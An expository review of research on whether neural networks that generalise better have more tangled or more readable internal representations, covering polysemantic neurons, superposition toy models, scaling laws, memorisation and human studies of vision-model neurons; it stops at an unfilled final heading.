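# Generalisation and the interpretability of neural network representations

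## What is being compared, and how each side is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Neural networks now classify images, translate text and write software, using rules that no programmer wrote. Interpretability research tries to work out those rules by examining the inside of a trained network. Researchers disagree about whether this is harder when a network performs well on new inputs. Some expect that the better a network performs, the more its internal activity will mix unrelated things, and the harder it will be to understand. Others expect networks that perform well to keep unrelated things separate, or think the mixing matters little because a second procedure can separate the parts after training.

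### Networks and their errors

A network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common one is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each position in a layer's output is a neuron, or unit, and its value for a given input is its activation. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, "neuron" usually means a whole channel, which is the outputs of one filter at every location. The network's representation of an input at a given layer is the full pattern of activations the input produces there. We can picture this as a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

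Generalisation is a network's performance on inputs outside its training set, whether or not they resemble it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the training error, which counts mistakes on the training examples. A low training error is weak evidence of generalisation, since a large enough network can memorise those examples. Test error counts mistakes on new examples from the same source. Out-of-distribution error counts mistakes on inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as night-time photographs for a network trained on daylight ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that a network generalises when it uses regularities in the training data to solve the task on unseen data. A network trained on randomised data may memorise all of it and still never generalise, because the data has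 no regularities to use.

Two networks with equal test error can have quite different out-of-distribution error. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that infinitely many functions agree on the training examples but diverge elsewhere, and that which one a network learns depends on the architecture, the optimiser and other details of training. A finding about one kind of generalisation therefore need not apply to the other. Many studies use a looser proxy for generalisation, either benchmark scores (capability) or model size. Larger models usually generalise better, but they also differ from smaller ones in width, and often in training data, and either difference could affect how readable their neurons are.

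### What it takes to read a neuron

To interpret a neuron, a researcher typically collects the inputs that activate it most strongly, looks for what they have in common, and then checks whether that description predicts the neuron's activation on new inputs. Interpretability here means how well a person, or an automated stand-in for one, can do this. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one thing and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) notes that such mixtures can make a network harder to interpret. When the cat-and-car neuron is active, its activation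 alone does not show which of the two is in the picture, so a researcher has to consult other neurons to follow the computation onwards.

Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic depends partly on who examines it. In a network trained on chest X-rays, for example, a neuron might respond to the faint horizontal lines that fluid in the lungs produces. A radiologist would recognise the sign, but a layperson would see unrelated X-rays and might well call the neuron polysemantic. The judgement also depends on the choice of inputs. Anyone who tested the Inception neuron only on animal photographs would conclude that it detects only cats, and anyone who looked only at another neuron's strongest activations might miss a second, weaker response.

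*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes each neuron by a logical formula over a fixed vocabulary of concepts, and scores the neuron by how closely the formula matches its activity. In an image classifier, the better the formula fitted a neuron, the more accurate the network was when that neuron was active (a correlation of 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1). In a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The paper concludes that the sign depends on the concepts one searches for. An interpretability score therefore depends on the vocabulary as well as the neuron, and changing the vocabulary may reverse the result.

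*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers mean by a "feature": a single neuron; a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons; an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions); and a component of a circuit, meaning a part of the network that helps to cause some behaviour. In what follows, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction. Such a direction may or may not match a single neuron.

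### Three meanings of "entangled"

People call a representation entangled for at least three reasons. Its neurons may be polysemantic. Separate factors of variation, such as an object's colour and shape, may share units. Or the activations for different classes, such as cats and dogs, may overlap so that no simple boundary separates them.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) includes a small constructed example of shared factors. Its network takes 64 input features and produces scores for two animals and two colours. Half of the features pass through a bottleneck of four numbers, which feeds both the part that scores animals and the part that scores colours. The other 32 features go straight to the colour part. Explaining the colour scores therefore also requires explaining whatever the bottleneck computes for the animals. The paper shows that a rewritten network,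 in which the colour scores no longer depend on the animal pathway, has a more concise explanation by the paper's measure.

The three properties vary independently. A neuron that is active only for red squares is monosemantic, because a person can describe it in two words, but it mixes colour with shape. A layer with one neuron for colour and one for shape disentangles those factors, but the classes can still be tangled. This happens if the task is to group red squares with blue circles, and red circles with blue squares. If red and square are coded as 1 and blue and circle as 0, the first group sits at (1, 1) and (0, 0) and the second at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no straight line separates them. An experiment that measures class overlap therefore cannot settle an argument about polysemantic neurons, even though the same word is used for both.

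A polysemantic neuron, which represents many concepts, is different from a concept that is spread across many neurons. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) notes that networks often show both. (A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that responds to exactly one concept, such as one's grandmother.) The paper also explains that overlap is to be expected when a layer has fewer neurons than independent concepts, because the layer cannot give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others. Researchers call this overlap superposition, and it is one proposed cause of polysemantic neurons. The next example shows that a layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition.

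### Rotating two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for cars and one for cats. A picture of a car gives the activations (1, 0) and a picture of a cat gives (0, 1). The next layer is linear, meaning it only computes weighted sums. Its score for "car" is the first activation, and its score for "cat" is the second.

Rotating the activation space by 45 degrees turns the first neuron into (car − cat)/√2 and the second into (car + cat)/√2. The car picture then gives (0.71, 0.71) and the cat picture gives (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both pictures instead of just one. The first goes up for cars and down for cats, while the second has the same activation for both.

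The next layer can undo the rotation with new weights. Its car score becomes 0.71 times the first neuron plus 0.71 times the second, which comes to 1 for the car and 0 for the cat. Its cat score becomes −0.71 times the first plus 0.71 times the second, which comes to 0 for the car and 1 for the cat. In general, if $h$ is the list of activations, $W$ the next layer's weights and $R$ the rotation, then $(WR^{-1})(Rh) = Wh$ for every input, so training error, test error and out-of-distribution error are unchanged. The usual penalty on large weights is also the same for both networks, because a rotation preserves the sum of the squared weights.

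So in a purely linear setting, accuracy does not indicate whether the neurons are readable. A nonlinearity between the two layers changes this. The table shows the rotated neurons after ReLU and includes two more pictures, one with both a car and a cat and one with a more prominent cat.

| Picture | Original neurons | Rotated neurons | Rotated neurons after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
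| Cat | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |
| Car and cat | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |
| Prominent cat | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |

The last two rows end up identical because ReLU removes the negative number, so no later layer can distinguish a car with a cat from a prominent cat alone. The original neurons have no negative activations, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and all four pictures stay distinct. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes different from every other set of axes in the same space. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) calls this a privileged basis, the standard term, and offers it as a reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful. The same paper found that neurons whose activity rises and falls with the rest of the population tend to be less interpretable, which fits the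 idea that features line up best with neurons that are active alone.

The privilege is only a tendency. If we add 2 to both rotated neurons, every activation in the table becomes positive, so ReLU has no effect and the next layer can subtract the constant and undo the rotation as before. The drawback is that the layer with the ReLU then does nothing nonlinear on these inputs. How closely features line up with neurons in practice has to be measured, and opinion has been shifting. Much recent work on language models assumed that neurons were the wrong unit and turned to sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found instead that neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which apply a nonlinearity neuron by neuron, give as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoders do.

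Nonlinear networks can also produce the same output from very different internals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each generate one particular image. Some were trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, and others came from an open-ended evolutionary search. Each neuron's complete behaviour can be drawn as a picture. The outputs matched, but the conventionally trained networks were disorganised inside, while the evolved ones came close to representing each factor separately. This shows that a good output is weak evidence of an organised representation, but it does not measure generalisation, because the task was to reproduce a single image.

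### Three claims that need different evidence

The most modest claim in the dispute is that, across models, generalisation correlates, positively or negatively, with how easy representations are to interpret. Testing this requires measuring both quantities on many trained networks. The correlations of 0.31 and −0.60 above do not test this claim, because they compare neurons within one network. The more familiar trade-off between types of model is also a separate claim. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes simple fitted equations as easy to understand but restrictive, and transformers, the architecture behind most language models, as hard to understand but highly expressive. One model is more expressive than another if it can approximate at least every function that the other can. Two networks with the same architecture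 are equally expressive by that definition, but they can still differ in how well they generalise and in how tangled their representations are.

A causal claim goes further, and it could run in either direction. Generalising well might require a network to mix features, or mixing might damage generalisation, as Kumar and colleagues suspect it does in large models. A third factor, such as the training data, might drive both. AISI observes that training runs with identical architectures can produce networks that memorise or generalise, and networks that are modular or entangled. It asks which training conditions lead to each outcome, but leaves open whether the split between memorising and generalising matches the split between modular and entangled. Settling the direction of any causal link requires an experiment that changes how mixed the representation is, holds the rest fixed as far as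 possible, and measures the effect on the error on new inputs.

The rotation example shows that the strongest claim, that nobody can understand a representation that looks mixed neuron by neuron, is not true in general, since turning the axes back by 45 degrees recovers a car neuron and a cat neuron. Superposition is a harder case, because no rotation can give each feature its own axis when there are more features than axes. The features themselves may also be hard to understand. AISI's *Interpretability*, a companion agenda, warns that future systems may have alien concepts that are far from interpretable to humans. A network could give each of these concepts its own neuron and people still wouldn't understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the opposite expectation, under the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism": the algorithms that generalising networks learn are human-understandable.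 They present it as a conjecture, and argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks through their internal causes, is intractable without it. This gives the field a reason to hope the conjecture is true, but it isn't evidence that it is.

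## Theory: why good performance might tangle a representation or tidy it

The usual argument that good performance tangles a representation is that there are more features worth representing than any layer has neurons. A network therefore has to drop some features or let several share the same neurons. Sharing corrupts each feature a little, but when features are rare, this tends to hurt performance less than losing some of them altogether.

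### Two features and one neuron

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made this argument precise with a network small enough to analyse in full. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values, each of which is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A weight matrix $W$ squeezes the list into $m$ hidden values, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and the same matrix, transposed, tries to rebuild the input:

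$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Here $b$ is a list of adjustable constants, one per feature. Training minimises the average of $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ matters. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the hidden layer.

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one hidden neuron. Each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, and when active its value is uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights are 1 and −1 and the constants are zero. The hidden value is $x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$.

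If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is exactly right. The outputs are also exact if only the second is active. Errors occur only when both features are active. With values of 0.8 and 0.3, the hidden value is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each output is too low by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform numbers averages 1/6. There are two outputs, and both features are active with probability $p^2$, so the expected total squared error from sharing is $p^2/3$.

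The alternative is to use the neuron only for the first feature (weights 1 and 0) and always guess the mean of the second, which is $p/2$. The first feature then adds nothing to the loss, and the second adds its variance, $p/3 - p^2/4$. Sharing the neuron gives a lower loss whenever $p$ is below 4/7.

| Probability that a feature is active | Cost of sharing the neuron | Cost of keeping one feature |
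|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |

At $p = 0.1$, the shared neuron produces about a ninth of the error. It is also polysemantic, because its activation rises for one feature and falls for the other.

All of this gain comes from the ReLU. A linear readout of $x_1 - x_2$ can explain at most half of each feature's variance, so in total it loses as much variance as dropping one feature would. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a version with on/off features in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. As the features become rare, the ReLU readout recovers almost all of the variance, while the best linear readout still recovers only half.

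The threshold also depends on importance. If the second feature has importance $I$, smaller than the first feature's importance of 1, then by the same arithmetic sharing beats dropping it only when $p$ is below $4I/(2+5I)$. For a feature a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.16. When Elhage and colleagues trained such networks over a grid of importances and probabilities, the solution changed abruptly from one arrangement to another, which they call a phase change, by analogy with water freezing.

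### Larger toy networks

For a linear network of any size, Elhage and colleagues give a loss with two competing parts:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first part shrinks as more features get a direction of full length. The second part, interference, grows as directions overlap. In a linear network, interference always cancels the benefit of an extra feature. A ReLU removes some of this interference. When one feature is active and another's direction points partly the opposite way, the other feature's output would be negative, but the ReLU sets it to zero. Adding a negative constant before the ReLU can also remove small positive interference.

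Shi and colleagues fit three features into two dimensions by placing their directions 120 degrees apart, and show that the network recovers any single active feature exactly. But if all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero and the hidden layer is the same as for an empty input, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases.

Training alone produces arrangements like these. In one example, a network had two hidden dimensions in which to represent five features. When features were usually active, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

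The hidden layer in this model is linear, so any rotation of it works equally well, and the results so far don't bear on whether individual neurons are readable. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to it, which made rotations no longer equivalent. With ten features and five neurons, every neuron was monosemantic when features were active at least about half the time, and every neuron was polysemantic when they were active 5% to 8% of the time. Between those ranges, the network had both kinds. A network that had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons showed the same shift. In the toy model, the rarity of the features largely determines whether training produces a tidy representation or a tangled one.

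A penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition from these networks but raised their loss. Elhage and colleagues expect the increase to be large in language models, where many features (facts about a minor public figure, for instance) appear less than once in a million words. That assumes a fixed number of neurons. If a network could skip the arithmetic for inactive neurons, it could split each polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones without extra computation. Mixture-of-experts models do some of this skipping by running only some blocks of neurons on each input, and Elhage and colleagues predict less superposition in them. Shi and colleagues looked for a direct test of that prediction and found none.

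### Storing features, computing with them and reading them back

A real layer also has to compute new features from old ones, and here sharing helps less. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of rare on/off features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width $m$. Adler and Shavit proved a much tighter limit for computation. Suppose each output indicates whether two particular features are both active. If a network of fixed depth and precision must be able to produce any ordered list of such outputs, the length of the list can grow only about as fast as $m^2/\log m$. The bound covers a family of tasks, and a single specialised task may need less width.

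Training does not always find shared computation either. The survey describes experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rare features. With a squared-error loss, the network computed the ReLU for half of the features and ignored the rest. With a fourth-power loss, which penalises large errors more heavily, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. Features were rare and neurons were scarce in both cases, so tangling depends on the loss as well as on those two conditions.

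Features in superposition can also be recovered more often than one would expect from looking at single neurons. Suppose that at most $k$ of $d$ possible features are active at once. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout that works for every such combination needs a width that grows almost as $k^2$. If the directions are suitable, a width of about $k \log(d/k)$ is enough for a procedure that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations. This is one theoretical reason to hope that researchers can separate mixed representations after training. But the guarantee assumes that they know the directions, which they have to estimate in a trained network.

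### Superposition and scaling laws

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used nearly the same toy network to study the disputed question of why the loss of language models falls as a power of their size. They gave the features different frequencies and controlled superposition with weight decay, a training term that shrinks weights. With strong decay, the network represented only about as many features as it had dimensions. Reversing the sign of the term, so that it pushed every feature's direction towards full length, produced strong superposition.

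With little superposition, the frequency of the dropped features determines the loss, so the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls with width $m$ as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. For $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width cuts the loss by only about 13%.

With strong superposition every feature has a direction, and the loss comes from overlaps between directions. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in $m$ dimensions add up to 1, so they average $1/m$, and so does the squared overlap of two random directions. The loss depends on squared overlaps, so it should be proportional to $1/m$, halving when the width doubles. The toy networks showed this scaling across a wide range of frequency distributions. The exponent changed from 1 to about $2(\alpha-1)$ only when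 a few features were far more common than the rest. At equal width, networks with more superposition had lower loss.

Liu and colleagues then analysed four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature and took its direction from the language-model head, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for every token. The directions must overlap because a vocabulary of more than fifty thousand tokens has to fit into at most a few thousand dimensions. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. Apart from a component that does not depend on model size, the loss fell as $m^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$.

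That is a good match to the predicted exponent of −1, but it only compares two numbers. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis covers the head and not the intermediate layers, where people usually try to interpret neurons. The researchers also chose to treat tokens as features. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer layers must also contribute to the loss, that they have not solved the toy model mathematically, and that they did not study why language models end up in strong superposition.

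The theory is also compatible with either a positive or a negative correlation between capability and readability. At a fixed width, a network that represents more features has a lower loss, so performance and tangling rise together. If the set of features stays fixed while the width grows, the loss and the overlaps between features both fall, so better performance comes with less interference per pair. Real models differ in both width and the number of features they represent, so either pattern could appear when they are compared.

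### What limited width leaves out

These results are about how well a network of limited width can fit its data, not about the difference between training error and test error. Liu and colleagues sampled new data at every training step, and the original toy networks also had unlimited data, so the networks had no fixed set of examples to memorise, and training error and test error measured the same thing. A network with superposition does better on new inputs here only because it does better on all inputs from the same distribution.

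The advantage of sharing can reverse out of distribution. In the two-feature example at $p = 0.1$, sharing a neuron gave about a ninth of the error of keeping only one feature. If the same networks are then given inputs on which both features are always active, the shared neuron has an error of 0.333, while the network that keeps one feature and outputs a constant 0.05 for the other has an error of 0.286. Sharing does worse here because it works well only when the two features rarely occur together.

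Elhage and colleagues perturbed the inputs of their toy networks by up to a tenth of the average input's size, in whichever direction did the most harm. Vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, because a perturbation can affect many overlapping directions at once. Shi and colleagues surveyed the literature and found no general result showing that superposition improves generalisation or out-of-distribution behaviour.

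### Storing examples or storing features

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) returned to the toy network but limited its training set, which introduced a difference between training and test error that the earlier work lacked. According to Anthropic's summary, networks trained on few examples overfitted by storing individual data points in superposition, while networks trained on many examples stored features in superposition and generalised. In between, the networks showed double descent, in which test error gets worse before it improves again.

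Storing data points makes sense as a strategy because each one is so rare. "This is training example 17" is true of only one input, and no input can be both example 17 and example 18. Such features never interfere by being active together, which is the ideal case for sharing. One of the paper's authors made this point in a comment on LessWrong, and added that an extension by Adam Jermyn, in which some of the data repeat, found single-example features and general features in the same network. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan describe three regimes in the toy model and discuss an intermediate one. An independent post, *More findings on memorization and double descent*, replicated some of the original results.

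Superposition appears on both sides of the transition, so a memorising network and a generalising one can both have overlapping directions and polysemantic neurons. The directions stand for individual training examples in the first network and for features shared across examples in the second. A measure that only counts how many things share a neuron would miss this difference. A person trying to read the two networks might still notice a large difference, because "has floppy ears" predicts activations on new inputs and "is example 17" does not.

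### Mixed neurons by accident

Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, showed that polysemantic neurons can form even without the scarcity discussed so far, when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Because weights start at random values, two features may by chance start out closest to the same neuron. If training includes noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations, that neuron can end up representing both.

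Features could easily end up sharing neurons by chance. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron, even though about nine in ten neurons would be unused. Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

If a scarcity of neurons makes them polysemantic, separating their features without widening the network should raise its error. If the mixing is instead an accident left over from initialisation, a network with spare neurons could separate the features without raising its error. Both processes may operate in the same network, and Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

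### Why generalising might tidy a representation

The opposite expectation rests on the idea that general rules are shorter than lists of cases. Suppose a network must predict the prices of objects that come in ten colours and ten shapes, and that each price is a colour charge plus a shape charge. A complete list of prices has 100 entries, but the rule needs only 20 numbers, one for each colour and one for each shape. A network that has seen 40 of the combinations cannot predict the other 60 prices from a stored list, but it can if it has learned the rule and the charge for every colour and shape. If training favours compact solutions, it should therefore favour a representation that separates colour from shape, which is also the one that generalises.

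The argument only works once there is enough data. With 15 training objects, the list has 15 entries and is shorter than the rule. Similarly, Henighan and colleagues found that networks stored data points when data were few and features when data were many. Grokking, the sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data, looks like a late change from a list to a rule.

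A related argument concerns the number of tasks. A network that predicts only price can discard everything else, so a red cube and a blue sphere that cost the same may end up with identical activations. If the network must also predict weight and shipping time, each with its own colour and shape charges, it has to keep enough information to work out all three. The easiest thing to keep is the colour and the shape, which every task can reuse. (The "diversity hypothesis", that readable features appear when the training data are varied enough, is a close relative.)

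These arguments are plausible about what information a layer represents, but weaker about what individual neurons represent. As with the rotated car and cat neurons, a layer could mix colour with shape in every neuron and the next layer could still recover both, so the rule would be just as short. For features to align with neurons, something else has to favour that alignment, such as the ReLU in the modified toy network, and even there features aligned only when they were common enough. The arguments also assume that the compact rule uses properties people recognise. Colour and shape were easy examples because people already have words for them.

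### A curve that bends twice

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, published a sketched graph in 2019 that combines both expectations. He attributed it to Chris Olah, who later co-wrote the superposition paper with Elhage and colleagues. In the graph, interpretability first falls, then rises, then falls again as models get stronger.

The reasoning is roughly that very simple models are easy to read because they contain little. Somewhat stronger models are complicated but still too weak to form the right concepts, so they use confused approximations. Still stronger models have room for the concepts people use, so they are easier to read. Models far beyond human ability may rely on concepts people do not have.

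The middle rise fits one of the definitions of a feature that Elhage and colleagues consider, namely a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. On that view, a neuron responds to both cats and cars because the network is too small, and a larger one would separate them. The final fall comes from the alien concepts that AISI warns of, not from superposition.

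The curve is a conjecture, not a fit to measurements, and it is hard to test because its horizontal axis has no units. A finding that larger models are harder to interpret would fit either of the falling stretches, and the opposite finding would fit the rise. Testing the curve would require specifying in advance where it bends. Still, it gives a reason not to extend a trend among small models to much larger ones.

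### Generalising against telling items apart

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Bound by Semanticity*, derive a trade-off from a different kind of overlap. They imagine a system that sees two items and then a third, the probe. In the similarity task, the system must say which of the two items is closer to the probe. In the identification task, the probe is a copy of one of the items, and the system must say which. The system has limited resolution. It treats everything within a certain distance of an item as equally similar to it and everything farther away as equally dissimilar.

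Let $b$ be the share of all possible stimuli that fall within that distance, and assume that it is the same around every stimulus. In the similarity task, exactly one of the two items is within range of the probe with probability $2b(1-b)$, and the system then answers correctly. Otherwise it guesses. In the identification task the copied item is always in range, and the system has to guess only when the other item is in range too. The chances of a correct answer are therefore

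$$p_S = \tfrac{1}{2} + b - b^2, \qquad p_I = 1 - \tfrac{b}{2}$$

When $b$ is close to zero, identification is perfect and similarity judgements are at chance. When $b$ is one half, both are correct with probability 75%, the highest that similarity judgements can reach. Above one half both get worse, so overlap helps generalisation only up to a limit. At $b = 1/2$, the probability of correct identification falls from 75% with two items to 47% with four and 20% with ten, and for large numbers of items it falls in proportion to one over the number of items. Nurisso and colleagues report that a small ReLU network followed the predicted curve during training, and that a convolutional network and vision–language models showed the same limits. They suggest that these limits explain why large models struggle with scenes that contain many objects.

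The trade-off depends on the limited resolution. If similarity fell off exponentially with distance and the system could compute it with perfect precision, a steeper fall-off would improve both tasks. "Generalisation" here means success at judging similarity, not low error on a test set, and "overlap" means overlap between the representations of whole stimuli. A system could lie anywhere on the trade-off curve whether its neurons are monosemantic or polysemantic. The result therefore supports the view that broad generalisation needs some shared structure, but it doesn't imply that the sharing happens inside single neurons.

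### How much a network learns and how well it generalises

People who argue that good performance tidies a representation often also assume that networks that change their features more during training end up with better ones. Göring, London and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*. They measured the quality of a trained network's features by how much lower its test error was than that of a linearised version, which keeps the features the network had at initialisation. On some synthetic functions, the trained network's error was orders of magnitude lower after about 1,000 training examples.

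Göring and colleagues then trained networks on correct labels and on shuffled ones, which leave nothing to generalise from. A measure that tracks feature quality should separate the two cases. A measure of how far the network has moved from its linearised starting point separated them on the synthetic functions, but when they rescaled the network's output, the separation vanished while the test error hardly changed. Another measure, based on how few last-layer features the output relies on, did not separate them.

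Göring and colleagues also tried measures from the work on superposition. Feature dimensionality is the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. It is 1 for a feature with its own dimension and 1/2 for each feature in the two-feature example. After training on 20,000 examples, the first layer showed the expected pattern only with correct labels, with a few features standing out and the others near zero. In the final layer, the network trained on shuffled labels had this pattern, while the network trained on correct labels had a diffuse one. Their test losses were 6.4 and 0.0000002 respectively, so the network with the tidier final layer generalised worse. Göring and colleagues caution that there is no standard way to apply the toy model's measure to ordinary networks.

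Too much feature learning can reduce test accuracy. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, varied the strength of feature learning in image classifiers that all reached at least 99% training accuracy. An intermediate strength gave the best test accuracy in every architecture they tried. In one network, on a task with 100 classes, tuning the strength raised test accuracy from 53.6% to 59.8%. They explain the optimum with an analysis of a two-layer network, in which weak feature learning leads to overfitting and very strong feature learning aligns neurons too closely with directions that the training data happen to favour.

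Even when a network has learned the right features, they may be hard to see. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network on 32 binary inputs to report two properties. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network reached perfect accuracy on new inputs for both, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer, and that variation kept growing long after the network had mastered the property. Teaching the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the layer along its two directions of greatest variation, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy property alone. A researcher who relied on that plot would miss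 that the network had also learned the hard property.

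## Comparisons across trained vision models

Most comparisons of accuracy and readability across trained networks use image classifiers, because a person can look at the pictures that activate a neuron and judge what they have in common. Accuracy here usually means the share of correct answers on held-out photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images in 1,000 classes. This measures in-distribution generalisation if the network was trained only on ImageNet, but is closer to a measure of capability if it also learned from hundreds of millions of other images.

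### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues made one of the first such comparisons in *Network Dissection* (2017). They used about 63,000 images in which annotators had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where roughly 1,200 concepts appear. The concepts included objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, scenes and colours. For each neuron, Bau and colleagues took the strongest 0.5% of its activations and mapped the image regions where they occurred. They then compared these regions, $M$, with the regions $L$ that carry a given label, adding up the areas over all images:

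$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

Suppose a neuron's regions cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 2,000, and 200 pixels belong to both. The ratio is then 200/2,800, or about 0.07. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if the ratio exceeded 0.04, so this neuron would count as a lamp detector. They scored each network by how many different concepts had at least one detector.

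ResNet ranked first for readability, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. ResNet was also the most accurate of the four and AlexNet the least, so this early result suggested that accuracy and readability rise together. But ResNet's last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels and AlexNet's has 256, and each extra channel is another chance to match a concept.

Bau and colleagues also applied random rotations to the activation space of one AlexNet layer. As with the car and cat neurons, this leaves accuracy unchanged, but the number of concepts with a matching neuron fell as the rotation grew, and a complete rotation removed most of them. They concluded that readable neurons are neither necessary for accuracy nor an automatic result of it. The drop also shows that training had aligned neurons with nameable concepts far better than chance would. But the rotated network didn't come from training,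 so the test doesn't show whether networks that become accurate through training tend to be more readable or less.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the method can recognise only the concepts in its vocabulary. A neuron that matches a label is also not always easy for people to understand.

### Asking people to predict a neuron

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) uses a test of human understanding instead of the vocabulary. In its forced-choice task, which builds on work by Borowski and colleagues, a participant sees nine photographs that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant then sees two new photographs, one from each extreme, and picks the one that activates the neuron more. The neuron's score is the share of correct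 answers, so guessing gives 50%.

There was reason to expect both larger networks and networks trained on more data to do better. Larger networks have more neurons, so they have less need to store features in superposition. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people also use. The nine networks in the experiment ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people judged 767 neurons in all.

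All nine networks scored about 80%, and few of the differences were statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (a transformer that processes an image as a series of patches) scored slightly below GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% but did not predict their scores. When the examples were synthetic images, generated to activate each neuron as strongly as possible, people did worse overall, and scores seemed to be lower for more accurate networks.

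A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks, using test photographs from the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations instead of the very top. Performance dropped sharply, and it fell close to chance when the examples were synthetic. Participants had learned what produces a neuron's most extreme responses, but much less about its ordinary behaviour.

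### A score without people

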